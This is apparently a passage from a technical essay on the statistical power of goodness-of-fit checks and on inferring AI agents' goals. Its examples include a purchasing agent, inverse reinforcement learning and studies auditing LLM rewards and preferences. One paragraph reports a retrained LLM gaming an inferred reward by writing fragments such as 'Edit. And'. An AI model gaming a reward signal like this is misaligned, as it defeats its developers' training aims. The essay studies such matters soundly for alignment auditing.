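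λ counts only the differences between cells. The true rate varies between suppliers with a variance of 0.00314, and 2,000 × 0.00314 / 0.0963 gives the 65.1. Grouping by week averages nearly all of that variance away. Splitting each supplier's purchases by half-year adds nothing to λ, since the odd supplier is equally odd in both halves, but it adds 50 degrees of freedom and therefore more noise. This is one reason to avoid very fine cells. Quine and Robinson (1985), in *Efficiencies of Chi-Square and Likelihood Ratio Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, likewise conclude that the number of classes shouldn't be very large if the analyst can suitably restrict the alternatives.

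### Janssen's theorem

A natural response is to look for an "omnibus" test, one that works without any guess about where the error is. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on all such tests. Let h be a pattern of departure from the model, and let its length ‖h‖ measure how easy it is to detect. The scale is such that a one-sided 5% test designed for exactly that pattern has power Φ(‖h‖ − 1.645). Then for any test with false alarm rate α, any maximum length K and any small number ε, there is a space V with finitely many dimensions such that:

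|P_h(reject) − α| ≤ ε for every h orthogonal to V with ‖h‖ ≤ K

In words, every test has almost no power beyond its false alarm rate, except against a finite-dimensional set of departures. The theorem rests on a bound on the total power a test has to distribute. If h₁, h₂ and so on are orthogonal patterns of length 1, then:

Σᵢ max over |t| ≤ K of (P_thᵢ(reject) − α)² ≤ α(1−α)(exp(K²) − 1)

The proof treats the test as a random variable that is 1 when the test rejects and 0 when it accepts. If the model is true, this variable has variance at most α(1−α). The test's extra power against a pattern equals the variable's covariance with that pattern's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the pattern divided by their probability under the model. The likelihood ratios of orthogonal patterns are uncorrelated, and a variable with limited variance can't be strongly correlated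 with many uncorrelated variables at once.

For α = 0.05 and departures of size K = 2, the right-hand side of the bound is 2.55. A one-sided test designed for one departure of this size detects it 64% of the time. Under the bound, any single test can have 55% power against at most 10 orthogonal departures of this size, or 25% power against at most 63. If there are 1,000 orthogonal departures, any test has at most about 10% power against at least one of them. X² over about 1,000 cells treats all departures alike and has only 6% power against each.

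More data doesn't remove the limit. Janssen shows that the same bound holds at every sample size n if the departures shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps them equally hard to detect. A fixed error becomes easier to find as n grows, but at each sample size the test almost entirely misses some smaller errors.

The theorem concerns tests of whether a sample follows a given continuous distribution, but a goal model predicts a probability from the inputs, which is closer to regression. Escanciano (2009), in *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests*, reaches the same conclusion for regression models, where omnibus tests have substantial power against small departures only in a finite-dimensional "principal space" that the researcher usually doesn't know.

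With 50 suppliers, the rates can differ in 49 orthogonal ways, and one test can cover these reasonably well. The limit on a global test's power matters more when the error may depend on combinations of inputs. For example, 50 suppliers, 5 price bands and 4 prompt templates give 1,000 cells.

Calling a test "omnibus" usually means only that it will detect any fixed error given enough data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has this property, but at realistic sample sizes it mostly detects shifts in the median. *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity* (Inglot and Ledwina, 1996) describes earlier results showing that such tests have reasonable power in very few directions, which correspond to very smooth departures.

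### The case for adaptive tests

Inglot and Ledwina argue that a test can do much better by letting the data choose what to look for. They build on a test that the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1937. It measures how strongly the data depart from the model along k smooth curves, each with more oscillations than the last, and adds up the squares:

T_k = Σⱼ [n^(−1/2) Σᵢ φⱼ(Xᵢ)]²

Here φ₁ to φ_k are the curves, and Xᵢ is the i-th observation, rescaled to be uniform if the model is true. The data-driven version chooses k by Schwarz's criterion, which adds a curve only if it improves the log likelihood by more than half the logarithm of n. Inglot and Ledwina prove that, for a large set of smooth departures, this test asymptotically needs no more data than the best test designed for the particular departure.

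The two results are compatible because they concern departures from the model of different sizes. Inglot and Ledwina let the departures shrink more slowly than 1/√n and the false alarm rate go to zero. For departures that shrink as fast as 1/√n, Schwarz's criterion almost always selects a single curve, and the test has no power against patterns orthogonal to that curve. Janssen still considers data-driven tests worthwhile at ordinary false alarm rates, but recommends a selection rule that doesn't settle on one curve when the model is true.

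In a later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen (2003) concludes that no adaptive test is best overall. He also finds that when a test must guard against departures in every direction of a d-dimensional space, the departure must grow in proportion to d^(1/4) for the test with the best worst-case power to reach a given power. At d = 10,000 the departure must be about ten times as large as at d = 1, so detecting a misfit of the same size takes about 100 times as much data.

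I think adaptive tests work well when the inputs have a natural order, such as price or time, and the error changes gradually along it. Suppliers have no such order. In an alphabetical list, a single odd supplier sits among normal ones, and a smooth curve fits the resulting spike in error badly.

### Many weak errors or a few strong ones

X² adds up the squared residuals of all the cells, while the lowest supplier count, used in the earlier posterior predictive check, depends on only one cell. To compare them, suppose the test based on the lowest count rejects the model if that count or a lower one would have probability below 0.05/K for a single supplier, where K is the number of suppliers. With 50 suppliers, it rejects if any supplier has 28 or fewer cheaper items out of 40.

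With one odd supplier among 50, X² detects the misfit about 98% of the time, and a test on the lowest count detects it 99.7% of the time. If instead half of the suppliers have a rate of 84.2% and half have 94.2%, X² detects the misfit about 97% of the time, but the lowest count detects it only 36% of the time because no single supplier is unusual enough. With one odd supplier among 5,000 and 40 purchases from each, X² detects it about 18% of the time and the lowest count 96%, because the noise in X² grows with the number of normal suppliers, while the cut-off for the lowest count only falls to 25.

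Large-sample theory roughly agrees. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) studies regressions in which only a few of p coefficients differ from zero. Analysis of variance, a sum-type test, is close to optimal under some conditions when at least about p^(1/2) coefficients are nonzero. Multiple comparisons, which look for the largest individual effect, are optimal when at most about p^(1/4) are nonzero. Between these limits, both methods can perform poorly, and the paper suggests a method based on higher criticism. For 1,000 situations, the limits would be roughly 32 and 6.

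Higher criticism began with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist is proud of finding 11 significant results at the 5% level among 250 tests, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself significant. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to every level up to some maximum, usually one half. The analyst computes a p-value for each of N situations and sorts them from smallest to largest. The statistic is:

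HC = max over i ≤ N/2 of √N (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value. A large value of the statistic means that, at some significance level, many more tests are significant than chance would produce.

In one simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million standard normal values and replaced 1,000 of them with values whose mean was 2.04. About 280 ordinary values in a million exceed 3.45 by chance. The 1,000 shifted values add about 79, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. Counting values above 2.04 instead gives an excess of only 3.4 standard deviations, because many more ordinary values lie there. Donoho and Jin show that the best threshold for detecting weak, rare shifts in large samples is twice their mean, and higher criticism finds a good threshold automatically.

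The table compares three tests on a million situations. I calculated their approximate power at the 5% level, assuming all errors go in the same direction. The second row uses the numbers from the simulation. The higher criticism column uses HC⁺, a version that ignores p-values below 1/N.

| Errors among a million situations | Sum of squares | Largest value | HC⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 1 standard deviation | nearly 100% | 12% | nearly 100% |
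| 1,000 of 2.04 standard deviations | 90% | 43% | about 90% |
| 250 of 3 standard deviations | 48% | 92% | over 99% |
| 3 of 6 standard deviations | 6% | 98% | about 25% |

HC⁺ does well in every row except the last, which is the most like a single odd supplier. The original statistic would detect those three errors about 98% of the time, but one very small p-value can make it huge even if the model is true. In simulations by Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, the cut-off for 1,000 tests at the 5% level is 4.77 for the original statistic and 3.17 for HC⁺. At the 0.1% level, the cut-offs are about 30 and 5. An analyst who suspects a few badly wrong situations should use the largest residual, and keep higher criticism for errors too weak to stand out individually.

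Higher criticism also doesn't identify which situations the goal model predicts wrongly. Donoho and Jin's theory includes a range of error sizes in which an analyst can detect that some errors exist but can't tell which situations have them. The method assumes independent p-values. With 40 yes/no choices per situation, the p-values take only a few values, so the analyst should find the cut-off by simulating from the goal model.

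### Local levels

Some tests on the sorted p-values of many situations, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and higher criticism, work by comparing each one with its own cut-off. They reject if any p-value is beyond its cut-off. Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, describe such a test by how often each comparison would reject a true model. For the i-th smallest of n p-values, with cut-off cᵢ, the local level is:

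αᵢ = P(U₍ᵢ₎ ≤ cᵢ)

Here U₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. A high local level means the test is sensitive to that part of the list.

The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level if i/n exceeds the i-th smallest of n p-values by more than 1.22/√n for some i. For small i this is impossible, because i/n is less than 1.22/√n, so the local level is zero. This applies to the eight smallest p-values with 50 suppliers, and to the 38 smallest with 1,000 situations. Eight suppliers could therefore have p-values of zero without causing a rejection by themselves. The test is most sensitive in the middle of the sorted list, where a localized error has almost no effect.

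The divided split check also relies on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so it will usually miss a misfit that affects only a few parts of the data.

Higher criticism has its highest local levels at the ends of the list. A test can instead give every position the same local level, which Gontscharuk and colleagues consider natural when the analyst knows nothing about the alternative. For 1,000 p-values and a two-sided 5% test, that common level is about 0.0011. The smallest p-value then leads to rejection only if it is below about 5 in 10 million, compared with about 5 in 100,000 for a test that uses only the smallest p-value.

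Every choice of local levels involves a similar trade-off. Gontscharuk and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can keep all its local levels above some fixed positive number as n grows. Plotting a test's local levels before using it is an easy way to see which misfits it is likely to miss.

### More input variables

The odd supplier was easy to isolate because the analyst had one grouping variable with 50 values. If the error might depend on any combination of eight inputs, dividing each input into five bands gives 390,625 cells for 2,000 purchases.

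Larger cells help only if the error changes gradually across them. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculate how quickly the smallest detectable departure shrinks with more data when a sample of m points is compared with a known distribution in d dimensions. It shrinks in proportion to:

m^(−2s/(4s+d))

With d = 1 this is the T-Cal rate, and s again measures smoothness. With s = 1, detecting a departure half as large takes 5.7 times as much data in one dimension, 23 times in five, and 128 times in ten. An X² test achieves this rate if it divides each axis into about m^(2/(4s+d)) bins. For s = 1 and 2,000 points, that is about 20 bins in one dimension, and 8 per axis in three dimensions, or 512 cells with about four points each. If the smoothness is unknown, a version that combines several bin sizes loses little power.

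Guo and Zhu (2014), in *Model checking for generalized linear models*, describe the same problem for regression, which is closer to a goal model. Many regression tests compare the residuals of observations with similar inputs. With n observations, p inputs and a window of width h that defines "similar", these tests can detect errors down to about n^(−1/2)h^(−p/4). If the inputs are scaled from 0 to 1 and the window is 0.2, the factor h^(−p/4) is 1.5 for one input and 25 for eight.

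A test can avoid this by averaging the residuals of observations with similar predictions instead of similar inputs. It then behaves as if there were only one input. But it can't detect an error that depends on something unrelated to the prediction, so Guo and Zhu call it directional rather than omnibus. A reliability diagram has the same limitation, which is why it misses the odd supplier.

Guo and Zhu propose estimating from the data which few combinations of inputs affect the outcome, then testing the residuals along those. If the model is true, there is only one such combination, and the test is as sensitive as if there were one input. The test can include other combinations if the model is wrong. This should work well for an error spread over many choices, such as a neglected effect of delivery time, but probably less well for an error in 2% of the choices, because those have little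 influence on the estimated combinations.

### Reporting the power of a check

A passed goodness-of-fit test is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the test could have detected. The most direct way to show this is to plant a specific error in simulated data and report how often the test finds it, as Donoho and Jin did when they replaced 1,000 values in a million.

To measure a check's power for a goal model, the analyst specifies an error, such as one supplier from which the agent buys the cheaper item only 70% of the time. The analyst then simulates datasets as in the parametric bootstrap, but with the 70% rate for that supplier, and runs the complete check on each one, refitting the model each time. The share of datasets that the check rejects is its power against that error. Running the same procedure without the error gives the actual false alarm rate, which may be well below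 5% for a posterior predictive check.

If a check needs 1,000 replicated datasets for each p-value, estimating its power from 1,000 datasets with a planted error takes a million replicated datasets. The analyst can often avoid this by finding the cut-off once, from datasets without the error, and applying it to all the datasets with the error. With 1,000 planted datasets, the standard error of the estimated power is at most 1.6 percentage points.

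This table shows roughly what the results would be for the purchasing agent. I calculated them from the binomial distribution instead of simulating. The other 49 suppliers have a rate of 90%.

| Rate at the odd supplier | X² over weeks | X² over suppliers | Lowest supplier count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 5% | 12% | 12% |
| 70% | about 5% | 45% | 58% |
| 60% | about 5% | 80% | 93% |
| 50% | about 5% | 98% | 99.7% |

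The design can therefore detect a supplier with a rate of 60% or less, but not one with a rate of 80%. Because repeat queries to an LLM are cheap, the analyst can calculate this before collecting the data and adjust the design. The lowest-count test would need roughly 200 purchases from each supplier, or 10,000 in all, to reach about 80% power against a supplier with a rate of 80%.

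## What a passed or failed check says about the goal

A goal model can fail a check because it gets the AI's utilities, beliefs, choice rule or list of options wrong, or because it wrongly assumes that the choices are independent. Not all of these faults count against the attributed goal. If the model passes, a model with a different goal might have passed too.

### Five explanations for one residual pattern

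With a choice sensitivity of 2.2, the analyst's goal model predicts the purchasing agent's 90% rate at the ordinary suppliers but not its 50% rate at the odd one. The table gives five invented reasons for the failure, one for each part of the model.

| Part at fault | What is happening at the odd supplier | New data | Result if this explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | The agent also values next-day delivery, which only the more expensive item offers | Offer it on the cheaper item instead | The agent buys the cheaper item about 99% of the time |
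| Beliefs | The agent wants the lowest final cost but expects hidden fees on the cheaper item half the time | State that listed prices are final | 90% |
| Choice rule | The listings are long and confusing, so the agent picks at random | Shorten the listings | 90% |
| Independence | A software fault reused one stored answer for each batch of 20 purchases | Run the 40 queries again without the fault | 90% |
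| Options | The cheaper item was out of stock in 18 of the 40 purchases | Check which items each page offered | 90% of the purchases where both were available |

The first three explanations all predict a probability of exactly 50% for this supplier. They give the 2,000 purchases the same likelihood, so no statistic computed from those purchases can distinguish them. The independence explanation fits because the 40 purchases would contain only two independent answers, and an agent with a 90% rate gives one of each kind 18% of the time. The options explanation fits because 90% of the remaining 22 purchases is about 20.

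The attributed goal of paying less is wrong under only the first of the five explanations. The easiest first step is to rerun the 40 queries and log the options on each page, which tests the last two explanations. After that, the analyst can change one feature of the listings at a time.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the need for new data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest combination of reward function and choice rule is not enough to learn both from one dataset. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that assuming the wrong list of options can sometimes make the inferred reward badly wrong. Real failures, such as the shifts in odds that Buchanan and Foster produced by adding a third portfolio, can be just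 as ambiguous.

### Tolerance instead of a p-value

No goal model is exactly right, so almost any of them will fail a check with enough repeat queries. Suppose a model predicts that the agent buys the cheaper item 90% of the time and the true rate is 89%. A test at the 0.05 level rejects the model about 19% of the time with 1,000 queries, 91% of the time with 10,000, and practically always with 100,000. The model's error is one percentage point in all three cases, so the p-value mostly reflects how many queries the analyst ran.

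A more useful approach is to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable and then check whether the confidence interval for the error lies inside that tolerance. The table applies a tolerance of 3 percentage points to a prediction of 90%.

| Observed purchases of the cheaper item | p-value | Error, with 95% interval (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 | 1 | 0 ± 9 | Undecided |
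| 89,000 of 100,000 | about 10⁻²⁵ | −1.0 ± 0.2 | Within tolerance |
| 20 of 40 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −40 ± 15 | Outside tolerance |

In the first two rows, the p-value and the tolerance give opposite impressions. One row has the best possible p-value, but its sample is too small to rule out an error of 9 points, while the other has a tiny p-value even though the model is good enough. Sohail and colleagues used a tolerance of this kind, ±0.05, for the inspection game.

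The right tolerance depends on how the analyst will use the model. Suppose the two items differ in price by $10 on average. An error of 1 percentage point across all 2,000 purchases changes the predicted bill by $200, while an error of 40 percentage points at the odd supplier changes it by only $160. An analyst forecasting spending could accept both errors, but one who wants to know whether the agent treats suppliers differently could accept only the first, and so needs a tolerance for each supplier as well as for the total.

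More repeat queries also narrow the interval only for the prompts in the dataset. Estimating the error on other prompts requires more prompts.

### The posterior predictive null check

Suppose the model passes. To find out whether a rival would have passed as well, the analyst can run a posterior predictive null check, which Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022) introduced in *The Posterior Predictive Null*. It takes two models, A and B, that have both passed their own checks. The analyst simulates replicated datasets from each, computes model A's discrepancy statistic on all of them, and compares the two distributions:

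PPN = D( p_A(d_A(yʳᵉᵖ) | y) ‖ p_B(d_A(yʳᵉᵖ) | y) )

Here d_A is model A's discrepancy statistic, and D is any measure of the difference between two distributions. A plot of the two may be enough. If they are nearly the same, data from model B would pass the check for model A, or "fool" it, as the paper puts it. The analyst then repeats the procedure with the models swapped. There are three possible outcomes:

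- Each model's data pass the other's check. On these statistics the models are equivalent, and the analyst has to keep both or choose on other grounds, such as simplicity.
- Data from A pass B's check, but data from B don't pass A's. The paper recommends model A.
- Neither model's data pass the other's check. Each model captures something that the other misses.

Moran and colleagues illustrate this with points from three clusters and models that assume one, two, three or four clusters. All four models pass their own held-out checks, because a model with too few clusters can make its clusters wider. Data generated by the one- and two-cluster models fail the three-cluster model's check, but data generated by the three-cluster model pass the four-cluster model's check. The fourth cluster adds nothing, so they choose three.

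Two goals can agree on most choices, as they do for the purchasing agent without the odd supplier. The agent made 1,960 purchases from 49 suppliers and bought the cheaper item 1,764 times, or 90%. Under the price model, it prefers the cheaper item. Under a rival, the badge model, it prefers whichever item carries a "best value" badge. The badge was on the cheaper item in all but eight purchases, each from a different supplier. In those eight, the agent bought the cheaper item seven times, so it bought the item with the badge 1,758 times overall, or 89.7%.

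Suppose the statistic is the lowest number of cheaper items at any one supplier. By an approximate calculation, that number is 30 or less in about 23% of datasets simulated from the price model and about 32% of those simulated from the badge model. A check that flags only the most extreme 5% would pass nearly all the datasets from either model, so the analyst can't use it to choose between the two goals.

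A statistic computed on the cases where the two models disagree distinguishes them much better. In the eight purchases where the badge was on the more expensive item, the price model predicts about seven purchases of the cheaper item and the badge model predicts about one. The badge model would produce seven or more in fewer than one in a million datasets. The log likelihood of the whole dataset is also about 13 units higher under the price model, although both models pass the check on the lowest count.

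If the badge had always been on the cheaper item, the two models would predict identical probabilities for every purchase, and no statistic could distinguish them. The analyst would have to run new queries with the badge on the more expensive item. Forty such queries should produce about 36 purchases of the cheaper item under one model and about 4 under the other.

Models that are equivalent in this sense can all be wrong, because the check compares them only with each other. It also covers only the alternative models the analyst thought of.

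### How far apart two goals can be

Very different goals can fit the same behavior, as Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows, so confusing them could do harm. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

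If behavior varies continuously with the reward, as it does under the softmax, two rewards at almost any distance below 1 can provably produce arbitrarily similar policies. So bounding the error in predicted behavior does not, in general, bound the error in the reward. For example, in a choice between two options with a choice sensitivity of 1, a utility gap of +0.02 gives the first option a probability of 50.5%, and a gap of −0.02 gives it 49.5%. The preferences are opposite, but telling them apart reliably takes about 20,000 repeat queries.

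Slightly wrong assumptions can do the same damage. Agents that plan ahead usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. Suppose each move from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole path, all the extra terms cancel except the first, so they don't affect the agent's choices, and the analyst can't infer Φ from its behavior. But if the analyst assumes γ₁ and the agent's true rate is γ₂, a term of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) remains at every step. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh the real reward even if the two rates are almost equal. Skalse and Abate show that any error in the discount rate, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. The same is true of a wrong assumption about where actions lead. A wrong choice sensitivity does no harm,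 because it changes only the scale of the reward, not the ranking.

These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. A goal model with three parameters excludes most of the troublesome reward functions, but this helps only if the model still includes the true goal. The results on discounting and on the effects of actions don't apply to one-step choices such as the purchases. A strong preference is hard to get backwards, because an agent that takes an option 90% of the time would take it 10% of the time if its preference were reversed. A weak check is therefore least informative about near-indifferent choices and about agents that plan over many steps.

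### The Alignment Auditor

One response is to report every goal that the data allow, weighted by probability, instead of one best estimate. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They used reinforcement learning to make several small LLMs less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Since they knew the training goal, they could test the method by trying to recover that reward from the LLMs' output.

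For each prompt, they paired a completion o⁺ from the trained LLM with a completion o⁻ from the original one. The reward of a text is a weighted sum of numerical features taken from the LLM's own embeddings, and the model predicts:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))

Here φ is the vector of features, θ the vector of weights, σ the logistic function and α a fixed choice sensitivity. The formula is a softmax with two options. They put a normal prior on the weights and approximated the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

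Besides calibration, they used three diagnostics:

- **Posterior contraction** is the fall in the log determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures how much of the space of weights remains plausible.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the part of the uncertainty about a prediction that comes from not knowing the weights, as opposed to the randomness that would remain if the weights were known.
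- **Retraining** tests whether the inferred reward, used to train the original LLM, has the same effect as the true one.

The final reward picked the trained LLM's completion in 75% of pairs for Llama 3.2 (1B), with an expected calibration error of about 4 percentage points, and in 77% for Llama 3.1 (8B). On a second task, which used a helpfulness reward, accuracy was about 73% for both models. Irrelevant keywords were then inserted into prompts to test whether the posterior can flag unfamiliar text. The variance of the inferred reward separated text with the keywords from text without them with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity score alone reached 0.55 to 0.58.

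When Bou and colleagues trained the original LLM on the reward inferred after one round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. In a separate comparison, a single-round fit was 76.0% accurate and the five-round fit 75.2%, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the difference.

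They take the contraction of the posterior, from a log determinant of −196 with one round to −897 with five, as evidence that the procedure identifies the reward. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the log likelihood is concave, so at the optimum of their approximation each round can only narrow the distribution of each weight, even if the model is wrong. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one round or five, so the difference must come from the approximation, or from extra data if the single-round fit used only part of the dataset. Since the embeddings of Llama 3.2 (1B) have 2,048 dimensions, a difference of 701 in the log determinant makes the standard deviation of each weight only about 16% smaller on average.

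Retraining is a much better test because it can fail, and it did after one round. Success shows that the reward works as a training signal, but it doesn't prove that the trained LLM represents or pursues that reward.

### Preferences that did not work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities predict how hard an LLM works. They fitted the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues to seven LLMs' choices in four domains. The outcomes were numbers of lives saved in three domains (by religion, country or animal species) and political policies in the fourth. Over the 28 fits, accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889. Some of this accuracy was easy to get, since the LLMs almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. Average accuracy was lowest for policies (0.921), which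 have no such ordering.

They then asked the LLMs to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the LLM's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the LLM's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other LLMs compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

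If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of LLM and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger utility gaps didn't help, and neither did letting the LLMs reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays.

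The null result would mean little if the judges couldn't detect differences in effort, so they ran the same tasks with other prompts:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | Combinations with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
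| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | not given as a count |

The judges could clearly detect differences. Based on the interval for the first row, preferred outcomes could have raised the win rate by at most about 4 points above chance, compared with 27 points for a simple appeal.

This prediction, like the one for the odd supplier, could have failed for several reasons. The LLMs may not want these outcomes in any sense that affects their work. They may also treat the sponsor's promise as fiction, in which case the assumed beliefs are wrong. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the writing, so the LLMs don't ignore promised consequences altogether. But they may react to harmful requests because of their safety training, whether or not they believe the promise. A test with consequences that the LLM can observe, such as points it can spend later in the task, would help separate these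 explanations.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives, but they caution that they didn't test the latest frontier LLMs and that goal-like behavior might appear in other settings. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which LLMs' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

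### Real goals or summaries of behavior

According to one view, a good fit reveals something the system is pursuing. Bou and colleagues write that their method helps auditors to "verify what LLMs are truly trying to achieve". The best argument for this view is that a few parameters can predict choices they were not fitted to. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs, and for the most capable LLMs, Smolin and Wilder's inferred beliefs predicted decisions in framings not used to fit their model.

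On the other view, a utility function is a compact description of the answers to one kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman's results support this view, as does the failure of Yamin and colleagues' fitted costs to predict decisions under a changed prompt. Zhou and Ackerman argue that the standard methods don't find "desires" that motivate LLMs as the equivalent preferences would motivate animals, and that an alarming preference in such a fit is therefore not necessarily a safety concern.

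How much the disagreement matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between inferring a reward to imitate an agent and inferring it to understand the agent's preferences. Imitation doesn't require the true reward, only one that leads to the right behavior. A summary is likewise enough to forecast the purchasing agent's spending on similar pages. Predicting what the agent would do with new powers requires knowing the goal itself, or at least having a description that remains accurate in the new situation.

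Dennett's view, which MacDermott and colleagues adopt, lies between the two. If all that matters is whether a goal helps to predict behavior, the two sides differ mainly over how wide a range of behavior the predictions must cover, and researchers can test this. Pairwise choices between outcomes cover a narrow range. The analyst could give the purchasing agent a tool that searches other suppliers for a lower price. An agent that wants to pay less should use it, while one that only picks the smaller of two numbers on a page has no reason to.
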